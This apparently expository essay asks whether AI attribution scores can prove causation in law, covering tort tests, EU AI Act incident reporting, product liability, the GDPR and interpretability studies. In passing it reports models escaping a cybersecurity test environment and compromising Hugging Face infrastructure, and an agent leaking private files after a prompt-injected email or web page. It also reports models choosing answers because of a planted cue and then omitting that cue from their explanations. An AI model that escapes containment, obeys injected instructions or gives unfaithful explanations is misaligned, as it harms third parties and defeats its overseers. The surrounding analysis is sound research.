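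In a negligence claim, the court asks what would have happened without the careless conduct. If the courier argues that the bank carelessly trained its model on one bad year in her district, the court compares the model's decision with what a carefully trained model would have returned for the same application, including the same postcode. Neither her scores nor the engineer's rerun helps establish what that other model would have returned. Somebody would have to train it or estimate its output another way.

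*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes what a victim must prove under different European liability rules. In a fault-based claim, the victim must prove that the defendant fell short of a standard of care and so caused the damage. Under product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Where the law imposes strict liability for a dangerous activity, it is enough that the risk materialised. The paper examines accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, and assumes that the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs. It concludes that even with this evidence, causation can be so hard to prove that the law should ease the victim's burden.

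In the either-input model, neither input passes the but-for test. In the both-inputs model, both do.

### When more than one cause was enough

The classic difficulty for the but-for test is a harm with two causes, each sufficient on its own. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, sparks from a locomotive started one fire and an unknown person started another. The fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. The court held the railway liable anyway.

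The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test explains that result. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright named and refined it in 1985. The railway's fire, dry timber and wind were together sufficient without the other fire, and the railway's fire was necessary to that set. All the inputs in both small models pass the test.

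Wright added that a set counts only if the causal process it describes was actually completed. The lender's software refused an applicant because of a bankruptcy and never read the fraud alert on the same file. The process by which alerts lead to refusals never started, so on Wright's account the alert was not a cause, although Shapley values assign it half the credit.

US courts mostly treat several sufficient causes as an exception. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, makes but-for causation the general rule and adds a separate rule for acts that were each enough to cause the harm. A judge therefore has to know which kind of case it is before choosing the rule, and can't tell from two scores of 0.5.

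Some courts use a looser test and ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. Of all the legal tests, this one sounds most like an attribution. An expert could tell the jury that the postcode contributed five of the eight points, which is more than trivial.

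But the same instruction has an optional sentence that rules out conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit this sentence when there were several independent sufficient causes. With the sentence included, the courier's postcode would not count as a substantial factor, because the bank would also have refused her at 11%. A jury could find every input in both small models to be a substantial factor, provided the judge omitted the sentence for the either-input model.

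English law has a similar idea, called material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after years of inhaling silica dust. Some of the dust came from hammers, for which his employer was not at fault, and some from grinders whose extraction ducts the employer had failed to keep clear. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders. The House of Lords held that he only had to prove that this dust had contributed materially to the disease, meaning more than negligibly.

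A lawyer might argue that the postcode contributed materially to the refusal, because points of risk accumulate rather like dust. But more dust generally makes the disease worse, whereas the cut-off means that estimates of 14% and 11% lead to the same refusal. Showing that the postcode contributed to the estimate therefore isn't enough to show that it contributed to the decision. In the small models, each input would probably count as a material contribution to the both-inputs model's output, and arguably to the either-input model's output.

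### Probabilities and the single case

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, US courts distinguish general causation, whether the substance can cause the disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's disease. Steering a language model with a latent is evidence of general causation, and resetting the latent on the original prompt is evidence of specific causation. In both small models, each input can change the output, but at the actual inputs, removing one changes the output only in the both-inputs model.

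A claimant in an English or American civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, which lawyers usually explain as a probability above 50%. German law demands more, since the judge must be convinced that the claim is true. The courier's postcode accounts for five of the eight points, and a juror might misread this 62.5% attribution as the probability that the postcode decided the case. The rerun shows that this probability is close to zero. Similarly, the scores of 0.5 do not mean that each small model's inputs have an even chance of being causes.

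Courts have a rule for turning statistics about a population into a probability for one claimant. Let RR be the relative risk, which is the rate of the disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. Then:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 25 in 1,000 exposed people do, the relative risk (RR) is 2.5. Fifteen of the 25 cases are extra, so the probability that the exposure caused any one of the 25 is 60%. This probability passes 50% when the exposure more than doubles the risk. A US appeals court applied this threshold in 1995, in the later round of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, and ruled against parents who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. None of the parents' statistical evidence showed that the drug doubled the risk.

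The courier's district shows how badly the rule can work when better evidence is available. Its refusal rate of 40%, against 20% elsewhere, gives a relative risk of 2 and a probability of 50%, just short of what a claimant needs. The engineers' test with replaced postcodes, in which refusals fell from 400 to 300, gives a relative risk of 1.33 and a probability of 25%. All 400 applicants would lose in court, including the hundred whose refusals depended on their postcodes, even though rerunning the applications one at a time identifies those hundred.

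The formula can also give too low a figure because, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out, it counts only the net change. Suppose that with an average postcode, 250 of the refused applicants would have been approved and 150 of the approved ones refused. Refusals would still fall by 100, but the probability that a refused applicant's postcode made the difference would be 250 in 400, or 62.5%.

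If each input in the small models is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the formula gives a probability of 50% for an input of the either-input model and 100% for an input of the both-inputs model. The 50% is an average over cases, and for the actual inputs, the but-for answer in the either-input model is no.

The increase in risk was much smaller in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case. Asbestos at a woman's workplace had raised her risk of mesothelioma, the cancer that killed her, by 18%. By the formula, the probability that it caused her cancer was about 15%. Her daughter still won, because English courts accept a material increase in risk in place of causation for this disease. They make this exception because science cannot trace the cancer to a particular source of fibres. The same argument would be hard to make for a loan model.

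### Systems that choose their words at random

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even an investigator with a complete copy of the model can't repeat the original event exactly. Suppose an AI agent leaks a private file in 20% of runs when an email contains a certain instruction, and in 12% of runs without it. In the incident under investigation, the email contained the instruction and the agent leaked the file. The investigator then has to determine whether the agent would have leaked the file without the instruction.

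Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that what the model would have done with a different prompt is simply whatever it does when someone runs it on that prompt. The agent leaks the file in 12% of those runs, so on this view the probability that it would not have leaked the file is 88%. Other researchers hold the random draws of the original run fixed, which favours answers close to the original one. With only two possible outcomes, their approach gives 1 − 12/20, or 40%, the same as the doubled-risk formula. Only the 88% figure satisfies the civil standard.

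Beckers notes that a preference for close answers suits only some purposes. The 88% figure alone would be a poor guide for a court. Deleting a comma that has no effect would leave the chance of a leak at 20%, so the same reasoning would give an 80% probability that the agent would not have leaked the file without the comma. An expert should therefore report both rates, 20% and 12%, and explain how the final figure follows from them.

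### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern have tried to define causes of single events precisely enough to compute them. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other factors W, such that if X had been x′ while W stayed as it actually was, the outcome would not have happened.
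3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The rest of the definition covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. In the example of the bankruptcy and the unread fraud alert, the bankruptcy fails the but-for test because, without it, the software would have read the alert and refused the applicant anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the software did not read the alert, it would have approved the loan without the bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy is a cause. The alert is not a cause, whatever we hold fixed. This result seems clearly right, but Shapley values for the two entries do not reflect it.

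Both inputs of the both-inputs model are causes under this definition. In the either-input model, the pair is a single cause with two parts under the 2015 version, but each input is a separate cause under an earlier version by Halpern and Pearl.

The Halpern-Pearl definition supports one attribution method, direct decomposition. In an earlier example, component A of an AI agent added 2 to the logit for "delete" and component B added 1, but B would have added 3 if A had been inactive. Suppose the agent deletes a file whenever the logit is above 1.5. If A is removed, B adds 3 and the agent still deletes the file. If A is removed while B is held at its actual 1, the logit is only 1 and the agent doesn't delete the file, so A was a cause under the definition. Subtracting A's 2 in the direct decomposition gives the same answer, apart from a small change in the rescaling factor, because the decomposition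 also leaves later components as they were in the original run.

So a score that misleads about the but-for test can be accurate about another respectable notion of cause, and an expert would have to tell the court which one the evidence supports. The answer also depends on how the expert describes the system. If the description leaves out the step at which the software reads the alert, the expert has nothing to hold fixed and can't distinguish the bankruptcy from the alert.

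### Serious incidents under the AI Act

European regulators often have to act before anyone has established a cause. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on serious incidents, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. If somebody has died, the deadline is ten days and a suspected causal link is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and its duty to investigate comes after the report.

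Attribution adds little at this stage. The causal link is between the system and the harm, so a lender that knows its model returned 14% and that this led to the refusal doesn't need to know which input was responsible. A provider that waited for an expert to work that out might miss the deadline.

The European Commission's draft guidance uses a form of the but-for test, but would limit causation to cases in which people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way. It would exclude incidents due to unexpected user errors. An explanation of the model's output can't settle whether a misuse was foreseeable. The draft also extends the ban on altering a system before telling the authorities to changes such as overwriting training data or modifying log files. An expert would need the unaltered data and logs for a proper test.

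Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* says the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same general starting date. But the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2027 for credit scoring and, according to the amending regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, the duty presumably covers few systems or none.

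Even after those dates, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that put its model into service in 2026 and never redesigned it would not have to report to the regulator under Article 73.

### Root causes in the code of practice

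Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. Ezell and colleagues complained that the code's third draft required a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one or what information to use. The final code of July 2025 is more specific and requires a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

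Of the European duties, this comes closest to one that attribution could help to meet, because "contributed" is a weaker word than "caused" and many attribution methods score inputs. A provider could honestly list the highest-scoring parts of a prompt as possible contributing factors. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. That should usually leave time to test the most likely factors.

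A root cause can include more than why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. They argue that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Scores for the words in the models' prompts might help explain why the models attacked, but not why the test environment failed to contain them.

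### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, the court must presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

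A further presumption applies in technically complex cases if, despite any disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, and shows that whatever remains unproved is likely. Under the directive's recitals, someone suing over an AI system needn't explain why the system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

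Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a shadow, and a motorcyclist behind it is injured. The manufacturer hands over the recorded data, but the motorcyclist's expert can't run the software. An attribution computed at the time shows that the shadow accounted for most of the braking command. That might persuade a court that a defect was likely, even though nobody has tested it. The manufacturer could then rerun the recording with the shadow edited out. If the car brakes just as hard, the attribution is much weaker evidence, though the motorcyclist may ask what else made the car brake.

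Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, are more sceptical about single-decision scores in this area. They argue that product liability calls for explanations of how a model behaves in general rather than of one decision, because the legal question concerns the whole model. They also observe that most explanation methods are not causal. They conclude that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any legal field they examined, especially those for correctness and for stating how confident one can be in an explanation.

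None of this would help the courier, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a presumption of causation for some fault-based claims, which might have covered cases like hers, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Data-protection law already applies to the courier's situation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what that phrase means.

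The judgment of February 2025 requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

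The court also suggested that, for this type of profiling, one way to comply would be to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but it left the decision to the national court. The judges were interpreting a right to information and had not been asked what would prove causation in a claim for damages. Supporters of interventions would therefore be reading too much into the remark if they cited it as recognition that people need counterfactuals.

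Still, a company that chooses this way of complying must know what its model returns for different data. It could then tell the courier, "With an average postcode, your estimate would have been 11%, and we would still have refused you." Her +5 doesn't support that statement, or any other about what the model would have returned for different data. A ranked list of scores might satisfy the more basic duty to explain which data counted, much as it can supply the reasons in a US refusal letter.

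### How accident investigators separate causes from circumstances

On 20 July 1999, fire broke out in the engine room of the *Nanticoke*, a ship carrying petroleum coke. An engineer had just cleaned a fuel filter on one of the generators. The filter had lost the grooves that helped seal it, and he had reused an old copper gasket because there were no spares on board. Fuel sprayed out and ignited on a hot part of the engine.

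*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on incident investigation, uses this fire to compare methods. In one of them, Multilinear Events Sequencing, investigators chart who or what did each thing and when. For each event, they then ask whether the earlier events were necessary for it and whether together they were sufficient. The leak and the hot surface were each necessary for the fire, and together they were sufficient.

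The same reasoning applies to background conditions. The fire would presumably have started even if the ship had been carrying grain, so the cargo was a circumstance rather than a cause. The fire drill that afternoon is harder to classify. It didn't cause the leak, but during the drill the chief engineer kept watch from a control room where he couldn't see the generator. Because of the drill, the crew also had protective suits to hand when the alarm sounded.

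The chart was not enough to determine which hot surface lit the fuel. It might have been an uncovered exhaust manifold or a tap sticking out of a cylinder, and either would complete a sufficient set. The chapter recommends reconstructions and experiments to decide between such hypotheses, but notes that investigators can't always get the resources. Aviation investigators sometimes use Why-Because Analysis, developed by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin. It likewise combines a but-for question about each link with a check that the listed causes were enough.

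Investigators can also accept weaker links than courts do, because they aren't assigning blame. The international standard for aviation investigations, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The instruction that raised an agent's chance of leaking a file from 12% to 20% qualifies as a contributing factor, although it fails the doubled-risk rule.

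The search for causes also extends beyond the event. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page. The agent would presumably not have sent the data without the page, or if the developer had screened its inputs properly. The page and the inadequate screening are both but-for causes, and each suggests a correction by a different party. An attribution over the agent's inputs could point to the page's text, but it can't assign a score to a filter that was never built.

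### Which claims a score can address

| Setting | Claim that someone must establish | Does an attribution score address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The harm would not have happened without the careless conduct | No, because it scores inputs or components and not conduct |
| Discrimination, but-for test | A different characteristic would have changed the decision | Only in part: a correctly computed non-zero score can show that the model uses an input |
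| Several sufficient causes, NESS test | The factor was a necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes, for exact Shapley values of the decision, if each factor can only push one way and no process was cut short |
| Substantial factor, material contribution | The factor contributed more than trivially to the harm | In part: a share of the estimate may not be a contribution to the decision |
| Doubled-risk rule | The exposure more than doubled the risk | No, it takes rates with and without the exposure |
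| Halpern-Pearl definition | Changing the factor, with some others held as they were, would have changed the outcome | Sometimes, for direct decomposition with a known cut-off |
| First report under Article 73 | A reasonable likelihood that the system led to the harm | Hardly, because the link runs from system to harm |
| Final report under the code of practice | Which inputs and failed safeguards contributed to the output | Yes for inputs, as a lead to test; no for safeguards |
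| Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the damage, or probably did if proof is excessively difficult | It may help to show that a defect or causal link is likely |
| Access to information under the GDPR | Which data the company used and how | Yes for which data counted, but not for what different data would have changed |
| Safety investigation | What would have prevented the accident or made it less likely | It can suggest what to test |

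## How well attribution scores predict the results of interventions

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that changing a high-scoring factor will matter in every model, but an attribution method could still usually be right about the models that banks and AI companies use. Researchers have been testing this since 2018, and they began by checking whether the scores depend on the model at all.

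### Randomising the model's weights

In image recognition, researchers usually display attribution scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers, computing the map again and comparing the two. Everything the model learned is in its weights, so a map that hardly changes can't depend much on what it learned. The plain gradient of f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new scores.

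Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), its maps depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. An expert who presented such a map in court would have got much the same map from an untrained model.

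*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in reply that the result depends on the task. The researchers trained models on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random model. Presumably, when an image has only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the model has learned.

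More recent results mostly favour the standard methods. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that, across three families of image models, the maps from most methods changed substantially after randomisation. But a new variant of LRP introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) failed the test, ranking pixels in almost exactly the same order after the researchers randomised the model's last three layers.

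The result can also depend on the measure used to compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image model, the model's built-in map had a similarity of 0.96 to its randomised version, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Yet the two maps agreed on the most important tenth of the image about as often as expected by chance. Integrated gradients changed more than any other method on the similarity scale, to 0.63. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another common similarity measure because earlier work found that it can stay misleadingly high when features of the input survive the randomisation.

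Passing these checks shows little about causes. Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends comparing every finding with the result for a randomised network, but calls even that a low bar. The courier's bank could run its attribution software on a randomised copy of its model in an afternoon. If her postcode still got about +5, nobody should rely on the score.

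### Changing only the top-ranked input

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, came closer to the courier's question. They trained models on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income, and ranked the inputs for 200 people in each with SHAP and LIME. They then had a search program try to reverse each decision by changing only one of the three top-ranked inputs. They define an input's necessity as:

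necessity = reversals found by changing only that input / reversals requested

This resembles the but-for test, except that the program may try any replacement value and sometimes has to find up to eight different reversals. To measure sufficiency, they held the input fixed and let the program change everything else. If the program could still reverse the decision, that input alone was not enough to guarantee it.

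On the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs per applicant, the necessity of the top-ranked inputs was never above 50% and was often below 30%. Their sufficiency was close to zero. Changing the inputs outside the top three reversed almost every decision, but this comparison is a little unfair because the program could change all seventeen together.

Attribution did better on the LendingClub dataset, which includes a loan grade with seven levels that the lender assigns partly from the borrower's credit score. SHAP ranked this grade first for 73% of borrowers, and LIME did so for 98%. When the program needed only one reversal, changing LIME's top-ranked input almost always produced it. Attribution seems to work well when one input dominates, but an investigator could probably guess the cause in such a case.

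Necessity also generally fell with rank, so changing the first-ranked input was more likely to reverse the decision than changing the third-ranked one. The exception was LIME's second-ranked input in the income data, usually education. An engineer who can test only a few inputs should therefore start with the highest-ranked ones. But on data like German-Credit, a witness who testified that the top-ranked input decided the outcome would be wrong more than half the time.

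*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies this test to LIME and SHAP in oil and gas exploration, on the view that the top-ranked input should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) extends the test to language models that explain their own decisions. A model recommends an adviser for a client with 18 recorded characteristics and names the three that mattered most. To test whether one of the three is sufficient, the researchers keep it and mark the other 17 as unknown. They also check whether a characteristic the model left out had a stronger effect than one it named, which an investigator would want to know before accepting the model's explanation.

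### Gradient estimates against the effects they estimate

Researchers can make a more exact comparison for components of a language model, because they can compute the gradient's estimate of each component's effect and then measure the true effect with activation patching. Zhang and Wang did this for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to nine billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also measured the error after applying their correction.

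| Task | Models tested | Error of gradient estimate | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which person a sentence refers to | 5 | 15–22% | 6–12% in four models, 47% in the fifth |
| Completing a sentence with a larger number | 4 | 7–44% | 1–34% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 36–66% |

The error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. In the two largest models, the error for recalling facts was 53% and 61%, similar to that in the smaller models. Part of the difference between tasks may come from how the researchers changed the prompt. For facts and numbers they replaced a word with a random one, while for the first task they only swapped names.

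Estimates can be far from the true sizes of effects and still put the components in roughly the right order. Zhang and Wang found rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.72 between the estimated and true effects. If there are no ties, 0.35 means that the estimates order about 68% of all pairs of components correctly, and 0.72 means 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation of 0.72 was for a model recalling facts, and the estimates in that case had an average error of 52%. An expert could reasonably have used them to decide what to test first, but not to tell a court how much each component contributed.

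The correction often helps least where investigators need it most. It reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task, but only from 61% to 57% for facts in the largest model. In the worst case, it more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%, because the change to the component was too large for the formula. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tested 256 components in each of several layers, some of which had more than 14,000. In one nine-billion-parameter model, using some of those tests to correct the other estimates gave an average error 17–26% lower than spending the same computing time checking only the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten components with the largest effects. For averages over many prompts about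 facts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75–79%. The same procedure increased the error by 52% on another task, so it also needs to be checked.

*Weight Patching* (2026) also reports fairly favourable results for attribution. Its exact test copies a component's weights from one model into another, and a gradient estimate identified a substantial share of the top components from that test. The overlap for individual neurons was smaller in larger models. The researchers recommend the estimate as a practical screening tool. OpenAI's comparison of two ways to rank latents also favoured attribution.

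But screening can fail completely on an unfamiliar kind of system. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects was 0.089, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that nobody should assume the estimates will work on a new design because they worked on an old one. After a robot accident, an investigator would have to check a sample of estimates on that robot's model.

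*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with direct interventions on latents. Agreement among the methods did not predict agreement with the measured effects. The methods share assumptions, so they can also share mistakes. If a bank ran three attribution methods and all three pointed to "postcode", it would have less corroboration than it might think.

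The same study found that attribution could locate inserted positive or negative sentiment well above chance, but could not locate deletions. This is a problem for investigations because some incidents happen when something is missing, such as a warning removed from an AI agent's instructions.

### CHIVE and the effects of prompt edits

The studies so far mostly used standard tasks and datasets. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, has the model under study answer each prompt 30 times, with most prompts drawn from real conversations between people and chatbots. An investigating AI model reads the answers, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question, which then stays fixed, to determine whether any one answer shows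 it.

The investigator next runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and has another model apply the fixed question to every answer. This measures the edit's effect on how often the behaviour occurs.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number below "max", so with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in one of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

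Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for explanation tools. Each item describes a behaviour and an edit, with the claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. They also filter out edits that changed several things at once, edits whose effect didn't recur, and behaviours without a clear cause. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

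A second AI model, the predictor, then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs, it can also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at each chosen word.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active latents at each chosen word, with a label for each.

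The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier tests, where AI agents had to uncover a quirk deliberately trained into a model. The table gives the probability that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
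|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of consultations. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result from November for detecting misbehaviour, where activation oracles averaged 0.796 on the same scale and a model that read only the transcript averaged 0.828.

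The tools did affect the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

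The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found only three for which the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the suspected cause led to the behaviour. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Those hints carried some information, but almost all of it was already in the conversation.

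The test has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly, so the test is a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score without trying the edit. The behaviours are also simpler than those that worry safety researchers. The test leaves out rare failures, which matter in incidents, because the behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of the original answers. The instruction that raised an agent's chance of leaking a file from 12% to 20% would count here as making no difference.

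In a summary on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive and, ideally, checking them by changing the prompt or the model's activity. They apply this to Anthropic's own safety reports, where a statement that a model "viewed" breaking a rule as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have broken the rule otherwise, and that is a counterfactual claim. They also suggest separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

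None of the three tools is a gradient attribution. They describe what is present in a model's activity, whereas a gradient also uses the weights to estimate how the output would respond if that activity changed. So the study doesn't show that gradients or Shapley values would fail the same test. One explanation it suggests is that the missing connection between cause and behaviour is in the weights, in which case these methods might still pass. The rules banned steering and activation patching because either would come close to running the experiment, but a gradient needs no altered run and might have been allowed.

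The result applies to an expert who lists the latents that were active when a chatbot gave harmful advice and presents them as the cause, but not to OpenAI's work on the "provocative" latent, which the researchers tested by steering. The same test design can be used with any method. For example, a lender could give one group of analysts the refused applications and another group the applications plus their SHAP scores, ask both which changes would have reversed each refusal, and check the answers by rerunning the model.

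### A planted cue and a scrambled control

CHIVE treats the results of interventions as ground truth. That is reasonable when the intervention is an edit to a prompt, but edits to a model's internal activity can give misleading results. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied this problem by planting a cause and then looking for it inside the model.

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each one, Eftekharizadeh inserted a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a certain answer was correct. The answer was always wrong. Without the sentence, the three models chose that answer about 22% of the time, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen the answer, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third did so 6.4% of the time.

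Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model still uses the cue while composing an explanation that never mentions it. Copying internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different answer moved it by 0.189. Almost the whole effect therefore came from inserting activity from another run, regardless of which answer the expert had named.

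Drug trials use a placebo for a similar reason. Patients may improve because somebody treated them, so researchers compare the drug with a pill that is the same in every way except the active ingredient. Any edit to a model's activity likewise disturbs the calculation, and the effect of interest is what remains after subtracting the disturbance:

specific effect = effect of the edit − effect of a matched edit without the suspected cause

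Making the placebo similar enough is the hard part. In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh easily found a direction in the model's activity that represented which answer the expert had named. This direction predicted the differences between cues almost perfectly on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased it and measured how far the first word of the explanation shifted towards what it would have been with a different cue. A shift of 1 equals the effect of actually changing the cue.

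The largest shift in the three models was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B. It was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than the shift from erasing a random direction with similar geometry. Many researchers would have reported, without further tests, that the explanation draws on the cue.

Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control, using the same procedure to find another direction from the same data with the labels scrambled. The labels therefore no longer showed which answer the expert had named in each case. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The random direction had not revealed the problem because it never went through the fitting procedure, which evidently picks out directions that affect the explanation even when the labels are meaningless. The two fitted edits were about the same size, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain the result. This control was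 also imperfect, because scrambling changed which pairs of answers the data linked together.

A rule fixed in advance required the control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect. Llama-3.2-3B failed this test. Of the other two models, one showed no measurable effect when Eftekharizadeh erased the direction, and the other showed only negligible effects.

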